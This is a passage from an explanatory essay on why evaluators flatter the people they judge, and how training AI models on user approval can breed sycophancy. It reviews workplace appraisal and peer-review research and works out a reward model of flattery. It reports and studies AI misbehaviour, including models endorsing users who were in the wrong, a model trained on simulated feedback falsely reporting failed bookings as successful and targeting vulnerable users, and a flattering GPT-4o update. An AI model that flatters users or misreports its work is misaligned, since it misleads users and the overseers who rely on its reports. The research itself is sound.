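| The assistant only | 1.14 | 0.59 |
| The assistant, with a faculty member reviewing the ratings | 0.77 | 0.69 |
| The assistant and a faculty member, both in person | 0.78 | 0.70 |

Adding a faculty member whose opinion the students did not know reduced the error by about a third, even though the students still expected to face the assistant. A review on paper worked as well as a meeting. These students' better memory scores suggest that they had watched more carefully, much like Mero and Motowidlo's note-takers. The evidence that they had become less lenient is weaker, because the differences in leniency between the three groups were not statistically significant.

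The purpose of the ratings had a much clearer effect on leniency. Fredholm told half the students that their ratings would help decide who got the more desirable and better-paid teaching posts, and the other half that the assistants would use them only to improve their teaching. On a measure where zero is neither lenient nor harsh, students who thought they were influencing jobs averaged 0.70, while those who thought they were only giving feedback averaged −0.26, which is slightly harsh.

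Every student expected to meet the assistant, so expecting a meeting is evidently not enough to make people lenient. This is encouraging for someone commenting on a draft, because comments are feedback and rarely decide anyone's salary. But the lecture was of average quality, and the earlier experiments had found leniency mainly towards poor work. The experiment also looked only at what the assistant stood to gain from the ratings. The students received the same course credit whether or not the assistant liked their ratings, so they had no reward of their own to protect.

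### Anonymous ratings

Employers could make ratings anonymous to reduce any leniency that comes from facing the ratee. Many already do this when employees rate their bosses, because a boss can retaliate. Doyle and Goffin (2018), in *Accountability and accuracy in subordinates' ratings of their supervisors' performance*, compared anonymous raters with raters who knew that the supervisor would learn who they were and raters who had to answer to an outside consultant. Both groups of accountable raters were generally more accurate than the anonymous ones, although not all the results were statistically significant.

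Doyle's thesis, *Subordinate Ratings of Supervisor Performance*, compared raters who answered to the person they rated ("appeasement-accountability"), raters who answered to a consultant ("accuracy-accountability") and anonymous raters. In all, 150 people rated videos of four trainers. Those who answered to the consultant did significantly better than anonymous raters on one measure of accuracy, how well a rater distinguishes the overall performance of different people. On the same measure, their advantage over those who answered to the person they rated fell just short of statistical significance.

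People whose ratings the supervisor could trace were more accurate than anonymous raters, even though the earlier experiments often found leniency. One possible explanation is that accountability to a ratee gives raters a reason to pay attention as well as a reason to be kind. The ratees in the videos were strangers with no power over the participants, who had much less to fear than an employee who rates her real boss under her own name. The participants' reason to be kind may therefore have been unusually weak.

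Tenbrink and Speer (2023) note in *Accountability during Performance Appraisals* that previous research had found the audience to be an important influence on the effects of rater accountability. An employer who makes raters accountable therefore also has to decide who will hear their explanations.

### From the laboratory to the workplace

Most of the raters in these experiments were students, and many of the people they rated were fictitious. *A Field Experiment Testing Whether Accountability Reduces Racial Gaps in Performance Evaluations*, published in *Psychological Science* in July 2026, reports a much larger test in a real company, where 3,266 managers rated 17,149 employees. The researchers examined whether an accountability intervention would narrow the gap between the ratings of White and racial-minority employees. They registered their analyses in advance, so they could not choose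 one for its results.

The researchers found no evidence that the intervention closed the gaps. The experiment was probably large enough to detect an effect, and they thought managers had probably noticed the intervention. Similar wording did change people's decisions in an additional online experiment. The researchers concluded that findings from hypothetical settings may not carry over to real organisations. This is a serious concern for the experiments on leniency, nearly all of which used hypothetical settings.

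But the field experiment measured gaps between groups, not leniency towards ratees, and the two can change independently. If managers give one group an average rating of 3.6 and another 3.4, and having to explain their ratings makes them add 0.3 to each one, ratings become more lenient but the gap is still 0.2. The experiment therefore does not show whether managers inflate ratings when they have to face the people they rate. To find that out, researchers would need a separate measure of the quality of the employees' work, which is hard to get for 17,149 jobs, though easy for 40 catalogue items.

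Other evidence suggests that leniency also occurs outside the laboratory. Chambers reports a 1997 meta-analysis of 22 samples by Jawahar and Williams. Ratings were a third of a standard deviation higher when they would affect matters such as pay and promotion than when they were meant to help employees develop. The difference was larger in real workplaces and when practising managers rated real subordinates. This research concerns the purpose of ratings, not whether raters must meet the person they rate, but it suggests that students rating invented people may feel less pressure to be generous than managers do.

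The relationship between managers and employees is one likely reason. *The effects of the leader–member exchange relationship on rater accountability* (2017) points out that participants in most of the experiments had never worked with the people they rated. Real managers like some employees more than others and depend on some of them to get the unit's work done. The paper proposes that managers feel more accountable to employees with whom they have a good relationship, and therefore rate them more favourably. Employees can also try to improve the relationship. The paper cites a meta-analysis of 21 studies (3,749 people) in which employees who tried harder to be liked tended to have better relationships with their supervisors.

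If this proposal is right, managers would be most lenient toward employees who are good at winning their favour. The paper did not test the idea, and a good relationship might instead make it easier for a manager to be frank, since both sides know the relationship will survive an unwelcome appraisal.

Ordinary workplaces use self-ratings too. Harvard Kennedy School describes a multinational financial services firm where managers normally saw employees' self-ratings before rating them, until a software fault hid the self-ratings in 2016.

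Leniency can do harm even when managers apply it equally to everyone. Latham and Mann (2006) observed in a review of the field that many managers dislike appraisals so much that they give all their employees high ratings. An employer then cannot tell from the ratings whom to promote or who needs help. *Rater Behavior as an Enactment Condition in Nursing Performance Appraisal* (Tumeh, Fekri and Almolla, 2026) describes large-scale evaluations of nurse anaesthetists in which raters' habits similarly made the scores less useful for ranking people. Likewise, if an assistant called every essay nearly ready, our writer could not tell from its comments which of her drafts to send to the magazine.

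## What people reward when they judge their own evaluator

A manager who inflates an appraisal is guessing that the employee would resent an honest one, whereas a company that trains an assistant on its users' ratings has a record of what they liked. Training on those ratings does harm only if authors reward something other than accurate criticism. If they rated accurate criticism highly, the training would encourage it, and our writer would probably hear about the November closure.

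To find out what authors reward in their evaluators, researchers need the authors' ratings and a separate measure of how good the evaluations were. Few studies have both, and one of the best is about scientists, who regularly receive written reviews of their work.

### Scientists rating the reviews of their papers

Before a journal or conference accepts a scientific paper, other researchers review it and recommend whether to accept it. For *Peer reviews of peer reviews* (2025), Goldberg, Stelmakh and colleagues asked people at NeurIPS 2022, a leading machine-learning conference, to rate the quality of reviews on a 7-point scale. The raters included 3,429 authors, who rated the reviews of their own papers, and about 4,300 other researchers. Authors gave their ratings after seeing their reviews but before the conference announced which papers it would accept.

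Authors rated favourable reviews of their own papers clearly higher than unfavourable ones, while researchers who had not written the papers gave both kinds broadly similar ratings.

Favourable reviews might have deserved those ratings, so the researchers compared pairs of reviews that were otherwise alike. In each pair, the same author had rated two reviews of the same paper, one recommending acceptance and the other rejection. The longer review was at most one and a half times the length of the shorter, and the average ratings from non-authors were within a point of each other. Across the 418 such pairs, authors rated the favourable review 1.41 points higher on average and, with ties split evenly, preferred it 82% of the time.

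The authors had little to gain from the ratings they gave, which had no effect on whether the conference accepted their papers and no consequences for the reviewers.

Authors also rated their agreement, on 5-point scales, that each review showed an understanding of the paper, covered what it should, supported its judgments and gave constructive feedback. Favourable reviews scored about a point higher on all four, with the largest gap, 1.28 points, for how well the review supported its judgments. This is a problem for any plan that asks authors to rate an evaluator's reasoning and ignore its verdict, because these authors seem to have found reasoning more convincing when it led to a recommendation to accept. If our writer rated only the argument about Christmas shopping, her rating could still depend on how she felt about its conclusion.

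This part of the study was not an experiment, and authors may have had good reasons for some of their preferences. They know their papers best, and a reviewer who recommends rejection may have misread something that only the author would notice. The non-authors' ratings are also an imperfect measure of quality. When two people rated the same two reviews and each preferred one, they disagreed about which was better roughly 30% of the time. But authors' superior knowledge could explain the whole gap only if hostile reviewers misread papers much more often than friendly ones, in ways that other experts overlooked with the paper in front of them.

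Goldberg and colleagues ran a randomised experiment on the length of reviews. They padded ten reviews by repeating the summary, copying in the paper's abstract and writing out the form's headings as sentences, which raised the average length from 268 words to 755. They then showed either the original or the padded version to 458 researchers who knew the field but had neither written nor reviewed the paper. The padded reviews scored 4.29 on average and the originals 3.73. Readers even thought the padded versions covered more of what a review should cover, although Goldberg and colleagues had taken care to add nothing useful.

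People with no stake in the work can also reward the wrong things, so replacing the writer with an independent judge might remove the preference for good news but leave a preference for long comments.

### Advisers who take the user's side

People who ask an AI model about their own behaviour seem to share the scientists' preference. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied requests for advice, in which the model judges something the user has done or plans to do. They first tested 11 leading models, which endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. Some test cases came from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they behaved badly. In 2,000 cases where the forum had decided the person was in the wrong, the models took that person's side 51% of the time on average.

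The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 people to see how users react to such answers. In two, participants imagined being the person at fault in a dispute from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised what they had done. In the third, 800 people described a real conflict from their lives and discussed it over eight turns with a model that tended either to take their side or to disapprove.

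Participants rated the endorsing replies about 9 to 15% higher in quality. They also trusted the endorsing model 6 to 9% more and were 13% more inclined to return to it. The differences were consistent but not enormous. In the live conversations, the gap in rated quality was about half a point on a 7-point scale, so people generally did not consider the critical model useless.

After the live conversations, people who had received endorsing replies were 25% more convinced they had been right and 10% less willing to try to repair the relationship. When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an endorsement.

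To test whether people were simply responding to a friendly tone, the researchers varied tone separately in one experiment, writing some endorsements and some criticisms in a warm, human style and others in a neutral, machine-like one. Endorsement significantly affected how highly people rated a reply's quality, but tone did not. In another experiment, participants read identical replies that supposedly came from either a person or an AI system. They rated replies higher when they thought a person had written them, but they preferred endorsement from both. The preference is therefore probably not limited to AI evaluators.

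Participants often described the endorsing models as "objective", "fair" or "honest", and an author who mistakes flattery for an impartial assessment has no reason to mark it down. According to Stanford (2026), where Cheng works, one likely reason for these descriptions is that the models seldom told users outright that they were right, and instead wrote in measured, academic language. One user had spent two years pretending to a girlfriend to be unemployed, and a model replied that these actions, "while unconventional", seemed to come from a genuine wish to understand the relationship.

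Every reply in the experiments either endorsed the user's actions or disapproved of them. Cheng and colleagues had no neutral condition, partly because people often took neutral replies as implicit approval. Comments on a draft can fall anywhere between endorsement and disapproval, and these experiments do not show how writers would rate a mixture of praise and criticism.

The right amount of agreement also depends on the role the user wants the system to play. A letter to the journal *Science* questioned the study's comparison with humans, and the researchers agreed in their reply, *Social calibration of sycophantic AI*, that no single human baseline is ideal. People use the same assistant as an adviser, an editor and a neutral outsider, and expect different amounts of agreement from each. This affects the 49% figure more than it affects the experiments, which compared two kinds of response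 directly.

### An assistant told to put accuracy first

Ordinary assistants are neither as critical nor as flattering as the versions that researchers build for experiments. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, by Naveed and Fain, compares the default version of GPT-5.4-mini, an OpenAI model, with three versions given special standing instructions. The researchers told one to put accuracy ahead of agreement while remaining respectful, one to be supportive and criticise only gently, and one to agree with the user even against the facts.

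They first ran tests without human participants. In one, the model answered factual questions, then a simulated user repeatedly argued for a wrong answer. In another, the model commented on poems, arguments and mathematical work, sometimes after the user had said "I really like" the piece. A second model judged whether that remark made the comments more positive. A score of 50% would mean it had no overall effect.

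Next, 198 people each wrote two emails, one to a shop that had sent the wrong headphones and one to a property manager about noisy neighbours. They got feedback from one version of the model at least twice, revised each email themselves and submitted it. An AI grader scored the first and last drafts from 0 to 5 without being told which was which.

| Model's instructions | Accuracy after repeated challenges | Comments more positive after "I really like" | Words added to each email | Gain in email score |
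|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put accuracy first | 81.9% | 65.2% | 14.7 | 0.34 |
| None (default) | 59.6% | 94.7% | 8.9 | 0.29 |
| Support the user, criticise gently | 44.7% | 91.6% | 6.7 | 0.32 |
| Agree with the user | 8.7% | 90.4% | 8.8 | 0.24 |

The approval ratings came from a different group of 200 people, who each discussed three policies with one version of the model: stronger moderation of social media, a four-day working week and a ban on single-use plastics. After each discussion they rated the model on 5-point scales. For treating their views respectfully, the accuracy-first version averaged 3.66 and the version that always agreed averaged 4.47. The accuracy-first version averaged 3.76 for satisfaction and 3.73 for trust, compared with 4.41 and 4.26 for the default. It scored significantly lower than all three other versions on respect and satisfaction, and significantly lower than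 the default on trust.

The accuracy figures come from factual questions that no participant saw, while the ratings come from conversations about policies on which reasonable people disagree, so the study does not show that people prefer a model that gives them wrong answers. The accuracy-first version was also instructed to push back directly, keep its answers short and skip unnecessary praise, so participants may have disliked its bluntness more than its disagreement. The experiment on tone by Cheng and colleagues suggests that disagreement matters by itself, although it compared warm wording with neutral wording and did not test bluntness.

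More reassuringly, neither of the flattering versions scored significantly higher than the default on respect, satisfaction or trust. This may be because the default was already very responsive to users' feelings about their work. In the automated tests, a user's "I really like" made its comments more positive at least as often as it did the flattering versions' comments. Approval seems to level off at about the amount of flattery that users already get. A developer who looked only at these ratings would have no reason to make the default more flattering, but would have a reason not to make it more candid.

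Second, the quality of the final emails did not differ significantly between versions. People who used the accuracy-first version added more words than those who used the gentle one, but the emails improved by roughly the same small amount whichever version people used.

The task may have been too easy to show a difference. Nearly two-thirds of the participants described their English as advanced, and an email complaining about headphones is unlikely to contain a hidden flaw in its argument. The grader judged each email mainly on clarity, politeness, development and correct writing. An essay can do well on all of these and still base its argument on unrepresentative evidence, such as sales from the Christmas season.

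Of the experiments with AI models described here, the email study is closest to our writer's situation, because people asked for comments on something they had written. But the researchers collected only drafts, not ratings of the model, so we don't know whether people who received candid comments on their own writing liked them less.

### Ratings given before the results are known

Authors usually rate comments before they know how useful the comments were. Universities have a similar problem when students rate their teachers at the end of a course. These teachers often mark the students' work, so the students are rating their own evaluators. Popular teachers may attract better students, which makes most comparisons between teachers unreliable, but two studies avoid this by using universities that assigned students to teachers at random.

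Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, compared students' ratings of their professors with the students' results in the professor's own course and in the compulsory courses that followed. Highly rated professors tended to have students who did well in the current course, but the ratings were a poor guide to how students did later. Students whose professors got the best results in introductory mathematics did significantly worse in later mathematics, science and engineering courses.

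Braga, Paccagnella and Pellizzari (2011), in *Evaluating students' evaluations of professors*, found that more effective teachers at Bocconi University in Italy tended to receive lower ratings from their students. They measured a teacher's effectiveness by how well students did in later courses. The gap between the best and worst teachers was about 43% of a standard deviation in later performance.

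Braga and colleagues explained this by supposing that students rate how much they enjoyed a course. A demanding teacher makes students work harder now, but the benefits come later, after they have filled in the evaluation form. As further evidence, they found that ratings varied with the weather, which affects students' mood but not how well they have been taught.

Students' ratings cover lectures and workload as well as marking, and neither study tested whether students reward teachers for lenient marks. The comparison with our writer rests on timing, because she too would rate a demanding reply before she could see any benefit from the extra work.

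Real ratings of AI assistants are consistent with this. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. An AI classifier flagged conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, or to judgments and actions that did not reflect their own values. In an extreme case, an assistant might confirm a user's theory that people are persecuting them. The flagged conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than the average conversation.

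The researchers also looked for signs that the harm had actually happened. Approval was still above average when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, presumably because they did not know it was false. When users seemed to have acted or made a judgment against their own values, approval was well below average. These users often expressed regret, for example after sending a message the assistant had drafted and feeling that it did not sound like them.

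Since nobody assigned users to different replies, we can't tell how the same people would have rated a more careful answer. The classifier also made mistakes, and people who rate conversations may not be typical. Still, the contrast suggests that users will give bad help lower ratings if they discover it was bad before rating it.

### When approval is a good guide

Users who can check a reply against what they already know are harder to flatter. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) examined posts and comments written in the second half of 2025 on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT. Many users found the praise irritating and wanted the model to get to the point. Some asked about things they could judge for themselves, such as the quality of their own writing, and caught the model flattering them. One user proposed deliberately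 bad business ideas and complained that the model supported them all.

The researchers found these posts by searching for words related to sycophancy, so the sample is mostly people who had noticed it and is weak evidence of how common they are. Noshin and colleagues also found that users dealing with trauma or loneliness often wanted affirmation. A high rating for a comforting reply may be accurate when the user needs comfort.

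More able students also seem to judge their teachers better. At Bocconi, Braga and colleagues found that in classes with more high-ability students, ratings conflicted less with teachers' effectiveness. These students may have found demanding teaching less of a strain, or recognised its value sooner.

People can also recognise good criticism when the work isn't theirs. Goldberg and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which researchers wrote a fake medical paper with known flaws, sent it out for review and asked journal editors to rate the reviews. The editors' ratings rose somewhat with the number of flaws a reviewer had found. This is a better test than most, because the researchers knew what a good review should contain. But the paper had no real authors, so the experiment could not show how people with hopes for the paper would have rated the same reviews.

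An author's approval is therefore most informative when she can check the comments quickly and doesn't much mind whether they are favorable. Someone who asks why a program crashes can try the suggested fix, and will probably approve of it if the program then runs. Approval is less informative when a writer asks whether her novel is any good, because she may wait years to find out and may care a great deal about the answer.

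Our writer hopes for a particular verdict, but she could check the date of the street closure in a minute. If the assistant told her the date was wrong, she might be annoyed, look it up, and then click thumbs-up because the comment had saved her from embarrassment. But if the assistant called the essay nearly ready, she would have no reason to look up the date and could sincerely reward that reply.

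## How an author's approval becomes a habit of lenient judgment

A single thumbs-up for telling an author that a draft is "nearly ready" barely changes an assistant, but companies train on many ratings. If authors tend to reward favourable verdicts, the assistant can become lenient with everyone's drafts, including those of people who never rate anything. This depends on how much authors value praise compared with accuracy, and on how hard the company trains the assistant to earn high ratings.

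### A reward with two parts

Suppose the reward for an evaluation is

r = q + b·g

Here q is the evaluation's accuracy, from 0 to 1, and g is 1 if the verdict is favourable and 0 otherwise. The author's taste for praise, b, is the extra reward she gives a favourable verdict whether or not the work deserves it.

Our writer's essay has a serious flaw. An honest evaluation has q = 1 and g = 0, so it earns 1. A flattering evaluation has q = 0 and g = 1, so it earns b. If b is 1.5, the flattering evaluation earns half a point more than the honest one.

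Training on this reward need not make the assistant flatter her every time, because developers usually limit how far training can move a model from its starting point. They set this limit because a reward only roughly measures what they want. *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on this kind of training describes a 2023 experiment in which Gao, Schulman and Hilton used a large reward model in place of people's real preferences and trained smaller ones to imitate it. When they trained assistants to score well with the smaller models, the scores from those models kept rising, but the large model's scores rose and then fell.

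The usual limit is a penalty equal to β times the KL divergence, a measure of how far the new model's probabilities have moved from the old ones. A large β keeps the model close to its starting point, and a small β lets the reward pull it further away. At the best trade-off between reward and penalty, the quantity

r − β × log(new probability ÷ old probability)

is the same for every possible reply. If it were higher for one reply than another, the developer could do better by shifting a little probability towards the first. Rearranging gives

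new probability ∝ old probability × exp(r/β)

where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x, and ∝ means that the results are rescaled to add up to 1.

Suppose that when a draft is flawed, the starting model flatters its author 20% of the time, or odds of 0.25. Training multiplies those odds by exp((b − 1)/β). With b = 1.5 and β = 0.5, the exponent is 1, so the odds rise to 0.68 and flattery rises to about 40%. If β is 0.1 instead, the exponent is 5, which multiplies the original odds by 148 and raises flattery to 97%.

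| Author's taste for praise | Flattery at β = 1 | Flattery at β = 0.5 | Flattery at β = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| b = 1.5 | 29% | 40% | 97% |
| b = 1 | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| b = 0.5 | 13% | 8% | 0.2% |

When b is below 1, the same training makes the assistant more honest, even though the author still enjoys praise. When b is above 1, a small excess under a loose limit can have the same effect as a larger excess under a tighter one. Training with an author whose b is 1.1 produces 40% flattery at β = 0.1, the same as with an author whose b is 1.5 at β = 0.5.

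The threshold of 1 depends on two generous assumptions. One is that the evaluator can tell that the draft is flawed. Suppose it can't, and that 70% of similar-looking drafts are flawed. An unfavourable verdict is then right 70% of the time and earns 0.7 on average, while a favourable one earns 0.3 + b. The favourable verdict earns more on average whenever b is above 0.4, so a fairly mild preference for praise is enough to make the evaluator lenient when it is unsure.

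The other assumption is that somebody measures q. The writer's click reflects only her own view of accuracy, and she thinks the essay is nearly ready. If she mistakes the flattering verdict for the accurate one, she gives it 1 + b and gives the honest verdict nothing. Training would then increase flattery even if b were zero and she wanted only the truth.

### When favourable verdicts start to rise

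Real assistants can write far more than two replies to a draft. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) showed that, for any set of replies, the change this training makes in a behaviour depends on the behaviour's covariance with the exponential of the reward, calculated over the starting model's replies. Covariance is positive when two quantities tend to be high together. (RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback. Their β is the inverse of the one used here, so a larger value means harder training.)

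For gentle training the rule becomes simpler. When r/β is small, exp(r/β) is close to 1 + r/β, and so

change in the share of favourable verdicts ≈ covariance of g and r ÷ β

Favourable verdicts therefore start to increase if, among the replies the model already gives, they receive a higher average reward than unfavourable ones. In the writer's case, the covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (1.5 − 1) = 0.08. With a very tight limit of β = 10, the rule predicts a rise of 0.008, from 20% to 20.8%, which matches the exact formula.

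Favourable verdicts can become more common without the evaluator becoming more lenient. If the essay were sound, the favourable verdict would be accurate and earn 1 + b, and training should make it more common.

The factor 0.2 × 0.8 shows why the starting model matters. Shapira and colleagues point out that training has little to amplify in a model that almost never gives in to users. This protection weakens as β falls. A model that starts by flattering users 1% of the time reaches only 2.7% at β = 0.5, but 60% at β = 0.1. *Don't Blame The Preferences* traces most of the initial flattery to earlier stages of training.

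Hard training can also reverse the effect of gentle training. Suppose every honest reply to the writer earns a reward of 1, most flattering replies earn 0.5, and one flattering reply in a hundred is so charming that it earns 3. Flattery earns less on average, so gentle training reduces it, from 20% of replies to about 14% at β = 1. Harder training, at β = 0.5, brings it back up to 19%, and at β = 0.1 almost every reply is the charming kind. A company that tested its assistant after light training would see it become more candid and might reasonably decide to train it harder.

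### How ratings become a reward

Developers don't know b. They estimate rewards from people's choices between replies, so Shapira and colleagues also asked which choices teach a reward model to favour agreement. For prompts in which the user holds a false belief, they found that the choices that matter are between a reply that endorses the belief and one that corrects it.

Agreement can win most of these comparisons and still earn a lower reward, because the strength of each preference counts. For example, one flattering reply might be compared with ten honest ones. 55% of people prefer it to each of the first nine, but only 1% prefer it to the tenth, which explains the Christmas problem unusually well. The usual reward model uses the logarithm of the odds, which is about 0.2 for each narrow win and −4.6 for the heavy loss. The average is −0.28, so the honest replies earn a higher reward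 on average.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models favour agreement with a user's mistake. They took factual questions and either added a user's mistaken suggestion or had the user challenge the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 replies that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Replies that endorsed the mistake scored higher on average for roughly 30 to 40% of prompts.

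They then tested whether this gap predicts behaviour. A simple way to use a reward model is to generate several replies and keep the one with the highest score. Generating more replies gives the model more influence over the result. This increased agreement with the user's mistake on prompts where agreement scored higher, and reduced it where correction scored higher. This is good evidence for the direction of the effect, although a question with a known answer is easier to score than an essay about city centres.

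Raters may favour agreement because it seems kind to the user, or because they share the user's mistaken belief. If the second reason is important, the bias should be strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the replies, since that person is certain to hold the belief. Shapira and colleagues therefore expect ratings by prompt authors to produce more sycophantic models than ratings by other people, but they did not test this.

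They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever a reply endorses a false belief, and they calculated the smallest penalty that stops training from making flattery more common. For our writer it is b − 1, or 0.5, which leaves flattery at its original 20%. The penalty is hard to apply because the developer needs a reliable detector of agreement and also needs to know that the author is wrong. The developer may have the answer to a factual question on file, but for the essay somebody would have to notice the November closure.

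### The worker who agrees with the manager

Economists described a similar incentive long before companies trained chatbots. Prendergast (1993), in *A Theory of "Yes Men"*, showed that workers have a reason to conform to a supervisor's opinion when their pay depends on that supervisor's subjective assessment. Overcoming Bias' *Why Yes Men* sets out the basic model. A manager wants to know some quantity, which a worker can estimate more accurately by working harder. The manager also has her own rough estimate. If nobody will ever learn the true figure, she can judge the worker's report only by how close it is to her estimate.

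Suppose a magazine's manager asks an employee how many copies to print and pays him for matching her own private guess. His research suggests 8,000, and her guess is 12,000. If he doesn't know what she thinks, he does best by reporting 8,000, because they are both estimating the same figure and his research is his best clue to her guess. The payment scheme then rewards honest work. But if he overhears her mention 12,000, he does best by reporting 12,000. She then pays him for repeating her own guess, and may become more confident in it because he seems to have confirmed it.

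The worker has an incentive to agree with the manager, which does not always mean giving praise. If the manager expected the issue to fail, the worker would say that it was going to fail. For the formula to cover authors who dislike their own drafts, g would have to stand for agreement with the author instead of a favourable verdict.

Prendergast concluded that a firm may do better without incentive pay, accepting less effort to keep workers honest. An AI company could similarly leave authors' ratings out of the reward for evaluations, though it would lose whatever it could learn from them about unclear or mistaken comments. The trade-off may be avoidable, since Ewerhart and Schmitz (2000) showed in *"Yes Men," Integrity, and the Optimal Design of Incentive Contracts* that an optimal contract can make a worker both exert effort and report truthfully.

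Overcoming Bias raises a different objection. A manager in this model should hide her opinion for as long as possible, but real managers with yes-men usually make their opinions clear. One suggested explanation is that their own managers will judge them partly by whether their subordinates agree with them. Authors also tend to announce what they think, as our writer did. She has no superior to impress, but she may want reassurance as well as an accurate opinion. If so, an assistant that agrees with her gives her some of what she wants.

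### Training on simulated users

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) ran an early experiment in training a model directly on users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that already had safety training, and used other language models to play the users and give thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings. After each round of conversations, they trained the model on the ratings, then repeated the process with the updated model.

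The conversations covered personal problems, travel bookings, decisions about risky behaviour, and politics. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. In the booking conversations, the reservation software failed, but the user could not see the failure and tended to give a thumbs-down when told about it. The model learned to report that the booking had succeeded. In the political conversations, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed, however extreme.

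At first every simulated user rewarded bad behaviour in their ratings, which is unrealistic, so the researchers repeated the personal-problems experiment with mostly sensible users. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful encouragement, the model learned to recognise them from how they described themselves and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

The reward formula suggests why a small minority is enough. Training adjusts the probabilities separately for each kind of prompt, so the result depends on the b of the author who would write that prompt, not on the average b of all authors. Suppose 98 authors in 100 have b = 0.5, the other two have b = 1.5, and the model can tell them apart. At β = 0.1, flattery of flawed drafts falls to 0.2% for the majority and rises to 97% for the two. The overall rate drops from 20% to about 2%, so a company that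 checked only that rate would think training had nearly solved the problem.

Williams and colleagues similarly found that standard tests for sycophancy and toxic language often showed little or no change after training. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the difference from the starting model disappeared.

The researchers' attempts at prevention had mixed results. Mixing in conventional safety data, up to three-quarters of the total, improved the test scores but did little to reduce the harm. Having a second AI model veto harmful conversations before training stopped the false booking confirmations, but the model being trained then learned to talk users out of booking, for example by raising doubts about the weather at their destination. An essay evaluator under similar pressure might stop calling weak drafts ready and instead steer the conversation towards the parts that deserve praise.

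When the researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning before it replied, the model almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user, although its training had not included any written reasoning. Such text may not reflect how a model reaches its answers, so it is weak evidence of anything like sincere belief. Still, it suggests that reading an evaluator's explanations may not be a reliable way to detect flattery.

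The researchers designed all of these users, and in the personal-problems experiment they gave the model unusually clear clues about who was vulnerable. None of the users asked for comments on a draft. The models are also small and old by current standards, though the researchers saw the same pattern in Google's Gemma-2 models, which were up to three times as large. The experiment is best read as a demonstration that ordinary training can produce these behaviours, not as a guide to how often it does.

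One of its arguments is independent of the simulation. A model usually has no information about the annotator who will rate its reply, so it can learn only what pleases annotators in general. But a user who rates her own conversation has already told the model a good deal about herself. Williams and colleagues note that the crowd workers in the experiments by Bai and colleagues also rated their own conversations.

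### Training on real users

The heart reactions that Han and colleagues used at Meta are an example of the covariance rule in real ratings. Messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive a heart. The researchers then trained three versions of a model, changing only the weight the reward gave to predicted hearts, which is much like changing b.

| Weight on predicted hearts | Hearts received, compared with baseline | Helpfulness score, compared with baseline | Replies containing "bye" |
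|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Each increase in the weight brought more hearts, more farewells and less helpfulness. Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. The reward model that predicted hearts was poor at distinguishing true replies from false ones, so any accuracy the assistants kept had to come from the other parts of the reward.

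OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025 appears to have gone wrong through a similar change in weights, though the company hasn't published the figures. OpenAI said the updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It blamed the weakening of its main reward signal on changes that included better use of feedback, the assistant's memory of past conversations and recent data. Each change had looked beneficial when tested alone.

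The formula shows how harmless changes can add up. Let the reward be w·q + b·g, where w is the weight on accuracy. Training then increases flattery of a flawed draft only if b is larger than w. As an invented example, suppose w starts at 1 and b at 0.8. At β = 0.1, training reduces flattery from 20% to 3%. If one team lowers w to 0.85, or another instead raises b to 0.95, flattery still falls, but only to 13%. If the company adopts both changes, flattery rises from 20% to 40%.

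OpenAI's checks before the launch did not catch the problem. Its automated test results generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve a launch measured sycophancy. The expert testers who felt uneasy were mostly concerned about tone and style. The small user trial could not have shown whether the model was sycophantic, because it relied on measures such as thumbs-up ratings and usage, and a model trained partly to earn thumbs-ups should do well on a test that counts them.

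Before withdrawing the update, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the harm. It later promised to test for sycophancy before each launch and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a release even when user trials look good. In its first notice, it also said it would give more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. That would help with comments on a draft if the company asked the author to rate them after the magazine had replied.

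This is the best-known case of approval training going wrong, but it doesn't show how much of the damage the thumbs-up data did, because OpenAI has not reported training the same model without it. Lambert blames the data more than OpenAI did, arguing that it overpowered the main rewards. His intuition is that reinforcement learning improves whichever objective is easiest to improve, and agreeing with someone is usually easier than finding the flaw in their argument.

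A later experiment isolated the effect of the reward, using AI judges instead of users. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested whether rewarding pleasant qualities such as supportiveness and social harmony also teaches a model to agree when it shouldn't. They picked 20 such qualities that seemed likely to have this effect and had an AI model write marking instructions for each. Nobody mentioned sycophancy, but the instructions for social harmony rewarded replies that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". For each quality, they trained one copy of a small Llama model to show it and another to show its opposite.

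After 10 training steps, the copies rewarded for the pleasant qualities agreed inappropriately only 0.3 percentage points more often than the copies rewarded for the opposite qualities. The gap grew to 1.1 points after 250 steps, 1.7 after 500 and 3.0 after 1,000, by which time it was in the same direction for all 20 pairs. When Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose qualities at random, the gaps went in both directions, so the effect depended on what the instructions rewarded. The effect was also small compared with how often both groups agreed inappropriately, which after 1,000 steps was 39.9% of the time for the copies trained for the pleasant qualities and 36.9% for those trained for the opposite qualities.

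## Whether approval training explains flattery in AI evaluators

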